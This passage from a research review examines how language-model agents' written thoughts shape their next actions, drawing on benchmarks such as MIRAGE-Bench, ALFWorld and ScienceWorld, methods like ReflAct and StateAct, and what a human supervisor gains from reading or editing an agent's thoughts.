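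The forced answer also leaves out any effect that evidence has through the model's thought, and that effect was large in the file-lock task. A crop with almost no immediate effect could still change the answer after the model described it in a thought. This omission matters little for DeepEyes, because random crops did not lower its accuracy even when it could reason about them.

### Plans that continue after an unexpected result

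A similar failure can occur when an agent's own action goes wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated company that has to message several colleagues about passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its command is faulty and the page still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent assumes the switch has worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

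The experimenters collected moments like this from six existing test environments. They gave a range of models the frozen task instruction, history and latest observation, and had each model write its next thought and action. When the environment had not changed as expected, the models acted on a false or invented picture of the situation in 20.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 56.4% (two Llama models) of cases. The experimenters also tested histories in which the agent had been repeating an action and should have tried something else. Models that completed every one of these cases failed in 22.7% to 59.1% of them. Some of these failures may come from copying earlier replies, a behavior Wan and colleagues traced in attention weights.

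These rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments that were likely to cause errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025. A model also labeled the agents' actions, and its labels matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160.

Ordinary runs look much more orderly. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) read 120 runs of three software-repair agents, 40 for each, and labelled how every step related to the next.

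| Relationship between steps | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought follows up or refines the previous thought | 83.2% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| Thought repeats the previous thought | 9.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Thought turns to something else | 6.3% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Thought contradicts the previous thought | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Action does not match its thought | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
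| Result misread in the next thought | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Result has no influence on the next thought | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 5.6% | 5.1% | 25.8% |

Contradictions were rare but could be blatant. RepairAgent, which ran on the old GPT-3.5, wrote at one step that its fix had succeeded and all the tests had passed, then wrote at the next that the previous fixes had not worked and the bug was still there. In the same run, it set out to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one, and it continued to step 38 even though it already had the correct fix around step 6.

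The agents' actions matched their thoughts at least 96% of the time. This is expected if agents closely follow their latest thought, but ordinary runs like these can't show that the thought determined the action.

Failed runs contained more repetition and more ignored results than successful ones. In RepairAgent's failures, 6.5% of results had no influence on the next action, compared with 0.9% in its successes. Bouzenia and Pradel treat this as a correlation, since a hard bug can cause both the repetition and the failure. They also compared only neighbouring steps. If an agent disregards its latest result because of something it read five steps earlier, that result is labelled "no influence" even though the agent is using its history well.

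### Where unused evidence drops out

An agent that sees a useful file but never opens it may have left the file out of the plan in its written thought, or may have planned to open it and then issued a different command. The run's outcome is the same in both cases.

An agent's thoughts can help show where it passed over a solution. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message friends who did not have an account with a payment app. After opening the help page, it listed the available apps in its thought, including "solution", and then reasoned that it should look for contacts in the phone app. Its next command opened the phone app's help page, as planned. The model had therefore passed over the solution while writing its thought, even though the thought named it. This seems to be the usual pattern in the solution-injection runs, since the judge rarely found an agent that planned to look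 at the solution and then failed to do so.

A quarter of AutoCodeRover's results had no influence on its next action, while only 6.2% had no influence on its next thought. This gap is probably due to differences in the labeling standards rather than to evidence often being lost between thought and action, since the agent's actions almost always matched its thoughts. A thought can respond to a search result by deciding to move on, and the next action may then use nothing from that result.

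A file may also have influenced a thought that never mentions it, as the hints did in Macar and colleagues' experiment. Reading a thought also doesn't show whether the model would have opened the file if it had written a different thought.

A thought swap could test that, and the solution-injection runs would suit one well. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37.1% of runs, but on 82.5% of tasks it did so in at least one of ten runs, so many tasks must have produced runs with and without the interaction. An experimenter could take a run where the agent discovered the solution file but ignored it, insert at that point the thought that the model wrote at the same point in a run where it opened the file, and force the next command. If the agent now opened the file, the original failure lay in the thought. If it still did something else, the model would have failed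 to act on a thought that it had written itself in almost the same situation.

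## What reliance on one thought means for robustness

A thought that misstates the agent's situation can keep causing errors, because the agent acts on it, and both the thought and the result of the action stay in the prompt. Kim and colleagues designed ReflAct to prevent this kind of failure, and one of their ALFWorld runs shows how it happens.

### How a wrong thought leads to a failed task

An agent that writes ReAct thoughts has to put a clean soap bar on a countertop. It has just opened cabinet 1, which contains only a soap bottle.

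1. The agent writes that it needs a soap bar, and that it can check the contents of cabinet 1 again. It picks up the soap bottle.
2. It writes that it should put the bottle somewhere and look for a soap bar in other places. It puts the bottle back in cabinet 1.
3. It writes that it will go to cabinet 1 again to check for a soap bar, and issues that command. It is already at cabinet 1, so the game replies that nothing happens.
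4. It writes that its last action was invalid and that it should try going to cabinet 1 again. It repeats the command, gets the same reply and ends up in a loop until it fails the task.

At step 3, the history showed that the agent was at cabinet 1 and that the cabinet held no soap bar. At step 4, the agent took account of the latest observation, since it called its last action invalid. But it didn't work out why the command had failed, which required knowing where it was.

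The mistake may have come partly from the agent's own earlier text. In its thought at step 1, the agent proposed checking cabinet 1 again, and that proposal was still in the prompt at step 3. A single run can't show whether the model copied the proposal or misread the history at step 3.

Kim and colleagues then tried a different thought at step 3, which stated that the agent was at cabinet 1, held nothing and still hadn't found the soap bar. The agent went to cabinet 2 and later completed the task. The history was the same in both versions, so the original thought caused the failure. It is unclear whether the model wrote the new thought under a different instruction or the experimenters supplied it. If the model wrote it, the model could read its position from the history when asked to. If the experimenters supplied it, the case shows only that a correct thought leads to a sensible action.

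Kim and colleagues describe a similar failure in ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science experiments. The agent had to boil some lead. It saw a cup of lead on a table, wrote "Now that I have lead", and left for the foundry without picking it up.

Agents often make this mistake. *Reflexion* (2023) reports that in failed ALFWorld runs, the agent commonly believed it held an item it didn't have. Over repeated attempts at 134 tasks, a ReAct agent's hallucination rate levelled off at 22%, with no sign of long-term recovery. When the agent also wrote down lessons after each failed attempt and used them in the next, it eventually solved 130 of the tasks. This only works if the agent can retry the task, so it doesn't help one that has already refunded the wrong charge.

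The damage from such errors depends on how quickly an agent recovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with a correct picture of its situation has a 5% chance of losing it at each step. If it never recovers, it will get through 30 steps without an error in only 21% of runs (0.95³⁰). If it recovers with probability *r* at each step, the share of steps it spends with a false picture settles at

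0.05 / (0.05 + *r*)

This is 9% if *r* is 0.5 and 50% if *r* is 0.05.

Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, measured how often ScienceWorld rejected an agent's commands. With Llama-3.1-8B using ReflAct, the rate was 14.5% in the first third of an episode, 44.1% in the middle third and 71.4% in the last. They interpret this as compounding errors, in which a bad thought leads to a bad action and then to another bad thought. But a single error without recovery would produce the same rise, since an agent that keeps repeating a rejected command adds an invalid action at every step. The later stages of a task may also require more exact commands. The figures show that these agents recovered poorly, but not that each error caused new ones.

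### Tasks that fail only when the agent thinks

Kim and colleagues compared agents with and without thoughts on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks. Agents failed some tasks only when they wrote thoughts, even with GPT-4o. Thoughts still helped overall, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 76.1% to 85.1%, a net gain of 12 tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the net gain was 10 tasks.

An agent may fail a task with thoughts and solve it without them purely by chance. This will sometimes happen if the agent solves the task about half the time in either condition. To distinguish chance from harm caused by the thoughts, an experimenter would have to run each task several times in both conditions.

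A third agent thought only once, at the first step, and then issued commands directly. In ALFWorld, it succeeded 85.8% of the time with GPT-4o, about the same as the agent that could think at every step. With Llama-3.1-70B, both agents succeeded 81.3% of the time. Later thoughts therefore brought no net benefit for these models in ALFWorld. Harmful thoughts may have cancelled out useful ones, or most of the later thoughts may have been unnecessary. Later thoughts did help Llama-3.1-8B in ScienceWorld, where it succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with thoughts at every step and only 14.7% with a single thought at the start.

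### Recovering before the action

Forced actions show how much harm a wrong thought does if the model acts on it immediately, but not how often the model would have corrected the thought if it had kept reasoning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, studied such corrections directly. They gave models 2,064 questions in maths, science and coding, began each model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, and let the model continue. They used four kinds of thought:

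- *uninformative* thoughts, made of filler phrases with nothing about the question
- *irrelevant* thoughts, which worked on a completely different question
- *misdirecting* thoughts, which worked on a slightly altered version of the question
- *incorrect* thoughts, which worked on the right question but reached a wrong answer

The main test used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every kind of thought tested reduced accuracy, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts reduced it the most.

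The models were much better at judging these thoughts than at recovering from them. When Yang and colleagues asked directly whether an irrelevant thought addressed the question, the large models were almost always right. Similarly, the grid agent correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the wrong question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only checked its work within the wrong line of reasoning. The soap-bar agent made a similar mistake when it noticed that its command had failed but never questioned where it was.

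Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct their mistakes changed accuracy by only −0.05 to +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, though the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. The two additions differed in wording as well as location, so location may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the gap fits the other evidence that text in the model's own reasoning has an unusually strong influence.

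#### Why a later study found better recovery

Von Recum and colleagues consider this set-up unrealistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. In their own experiments, models mostly recovered after a single altered step.

A likely explanation for the difference is how much good reasoning remained in the prompt. Yang and colleagues supplied all the reasoning up to the point where the model took over, and their full-length incorrect thoughts ended with a final answer. In most of von Recum and colleagues' tests, the model could still read its own earlier steps. It had also solved every problem before. Changes near the start of the reasoning did more harm than later ones, as one would expect if the earlier steps help the model recover. Newer models can't explain the difference, because three of the R1-Distill models appear in both studies.

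An agent's situation could resemble either study. If its earlier thoughts are still in the prompt and mostly correct, a bad new thought is like one altered step. If the chat template has removed them and the new thought starts from a false assumption, the agent can use only the observations and actions to correct that assumption.

Neither study tests errors that the model makes itself. A model may notice that an inserted sentence does not fit the rest of its reasoning, but when it rechecks its own misreading of the history, it may misread the history in the same way. Qwen3-8B could have reconsidered in the file-lock task, yet it reached the wrong conclusion in all 21 of the reasoning texts that led it to try to move a newly locked file. Tests with inserted errors may therefore overstate how well agents recover from their own errors.

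Recovery also takes extra reasoning. In some of von Recum and colleagues' settings, inserted noise or errors made the reasoning more than 200% longer. Recovery often included a brief expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its meaning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell.

#### Larger models do not always recover better

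The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest after short irrelevant thoughts. Yang and colleagues found that larger models in two other families had similar trouble, but von Recum and colleagues found that larger models generally recovered better.

The harm from an error in a model's reasoning seems to depend on the kind of error. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of disturbance into the reasoning of 13 models on maths problems. Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 50% to 60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Unnecessary steps reduced it by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

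A false statement that an agent holds a piece of lead is more like a wrong intermediate result than a switch to an unrelated question, so larger models may recover from it more often. But an agent has to find the contradiction in a long record of observations, whereas a maths problem usually states everything needed in a few lines.

### Making the thought restate the situation

One remedy is to make the agent write down its situation before it acts. ReflAct does this by instructing the agent to reflect on its state in relation to the task goal, whereas ReAct has it think about its current condition and plan its next actions. For example, a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle it needs to put on the toilet, rather than that it has found a spray bottle and must take it.

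Jung and Jung later rebuilt ReAct and ReflAct in their own code. The table shows the success rates on ALFWorld in both studies.

| Model | ReAct → ReflAct, Kim and colleagues | ReAct → ReflAct, Jung and Jung |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 93.3% | 80.6% → 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% → 66.4% | 45.5% → 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% → 60.5% | 29.9% → 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% → 83.6% | not tested |

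The gains for the two GPT models held up in the second study. The largest gain, for Llama-3.1-8B, shrank from 31.4 points to 5.9, which is about one standard error for 134 tasks. The difference between the two ReflAct results for this model is too large to be chance. It may come from details of the prompt or the software that ran the agents.

The improvement also depends on the environment. On ScienceWorld, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 55.9% to 57.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's did not change. In Jung and Jung's runs, ReflAct did slightly worse than ReAct with both models.

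A difference between the worked examples in the prompts, one per prompt, may explain part of this pattern. In ALFWorld, ReAct's example has a thought before only three of its six actions, while ReflAct's has one before all six. In ScienceWorld, both examples have a thought before every action. Some of ReflAct's advantage in ALFWorld could therefore come from thinking more often, as well as from what the thoughts contain. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that content matters, since Llama-3.1-8B agents that only stated their current state or their goal did worse than ReAct.

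They also report that no task failed only with ReflAct, and suggest that it introduces no new kinds of failure. With Llama-3.1-8B, this is weak evidence, because the other two agents failed so many tasks (78% without thoughts and 71% with ReAct) that at least one of them would share almost any ReflAct failure. With GPT-4o, ReflAct failed only nine tasks, and these may have been the hardest.

#### Which part of the restatement helps

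In *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), an earlier method, the agent fills in a short form at every step with the goal, its location, what it is carrying and where it has been, then writes a thought and an action. With GPT-3.5, this raised success on ALFWorld from 64% to 77%.

Across five open-weight models, the average rose from 58% to 66%. Most of the increase came from the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which went from 10% to 46%. The average for the other four rose by only 1.5 points.

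Rozanov and Rei also tested the parts of the form separately on the five models.

| What the agent wrote before each action | Average success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Thought only (ReAct) | 58% |
| State and thought | 58% |
| Goal and thought | 65% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% |

Restating the goal accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This suggests that many agents had lost track of the task, and it is evidence against the view that agents fail mainly because they lose track of their situation. The state did seem to help GPT-3.5, which averaged 22.5 steps per task without it and 19.1 with it.

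An agent's restatement of its situation can also be wrong. Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that tracked the agent's state from the commands the game accepted, and found that GPT-3.5's description was accurate 88% of the time. An inaccurate description might do more harm than no description, since it appears just before the action.

The agent also seems to benefit from working out the state for itself. When Kim and colleagues replaced the agent's thought with a description of the state from a separately trained model, performance fell. They attribute the drop to errors in the descriptions, but even the accurate table of locks did not reduce violations in the file-lock task.

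#### Comparing the state with a nearer goal

Jung and Jung argue that the final goal is too distant to guide an agent early in a long task. In their method, the model first writes a plan with four sub-goals. At each step, the agent names its current sub-goal and reflects on its progress towards it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method's success rate was 50.7% on ALFWorld and 33.6% on ScienceWorld, compared with 35.8% and 25.6% for ReflAct.

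They also tested an agent that had the plan in its prompt but still reflected on the final goal, and it succeeded in 27.5% of ScienceWorld tasks. The plan alone added 1.9 points, and changing what the agent reflected on added another 6.1. This is consistent with information in the prompt helping mainly when it shapes the thought. But 6.1 points is only 13 of 211 tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the comparison needs repeating.

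The method did not consistently prevent invalid actions from accumulating. In the last third of an episode, it lowered their rate from 71.4% to 49.7% with Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 39.0% to 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

None of these tests used a model newer than January 2025, and Jung and Jung's 2026 tests used only models from 2024. Current reasoning models may need such instructions less. Okcu and colleagues' grid agent, which runs on a reasoning model, spent most of its early reasoning describing the grid without being specifically instructed to.

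### What a supervisor gains from a decisive thought

When an agent's action closely follows its current thought, a single wrong or altered sentence in that thought can cause a harmful action, because the interaction history does little to stop the agent from acting on it. For the same reason, a person or program that reads the thought can often predict the next action and intervene.

In the invented knife example, the agent put down the unwashed knife with probability 0.80 if it wrote in its thought that the knife was clean. A supervisor who read that thought could have expected the mistake and stopped it. An agent that mostly followed its history would have made fewer mistakes, but its thoughts would have predicted its actions poorly.

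To catch an error, however, the supervisor also has to know the agent's situation. The soap-bar thought at step 3 proposes going back to cabinet 1, which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the agent is already there. A thought that states the agent's location is easier to check. Rozanov and Rei used their state-tracking program only to measure accuracy afterward, but a similar program could compare the stated location and inventory with the record before each command runs. This would be much harder in a code repository, where no short list describes the whole state.

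A thought also predicts what the agent will do next more reliably than it explains why, because it may not mention the text that shaped it. A supervisor who reads the thought might correctly predict that the agent will issue a refund but still not know which record, or missing record, led to that decision.

A supervisor who finds an error may be able to fix it by editing the agent's thought, as the second version of the soap-bar run suggests. Correcting a false fact may not be enough, as the edited lock statements in the file-lock task showed, so the supervisor should also correct the plan the agent based on it.

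Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's reasoning lowered its accuracy even when the meaning stayed the same, so it would be safer to change as little of the wording as possible. If the agent has already acted, the old thought may also remain in the prompt, where it can cause errors in the next thought.

Editing a model's reasoning requires access to it. Yang and colleagues could not run their tests on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users could not access those models' thinking. Only the company that runs such a model can inspect or correct its full reasoning.

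An agent can also correct itself in a way that a supervisor can follow. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, a ReflAct agent wrote that it was at countertop 2, holding a lettuce that it needed to cool. This was accurate, so checking its stated location would have revealed no error. The agent then tried to cool the lettuce with a fridge on the other side of the room, and the game returned a message that nothing had happened. In its next thought, the agent wrote that the command had failed because it needed to be at the fridge, and it went there.
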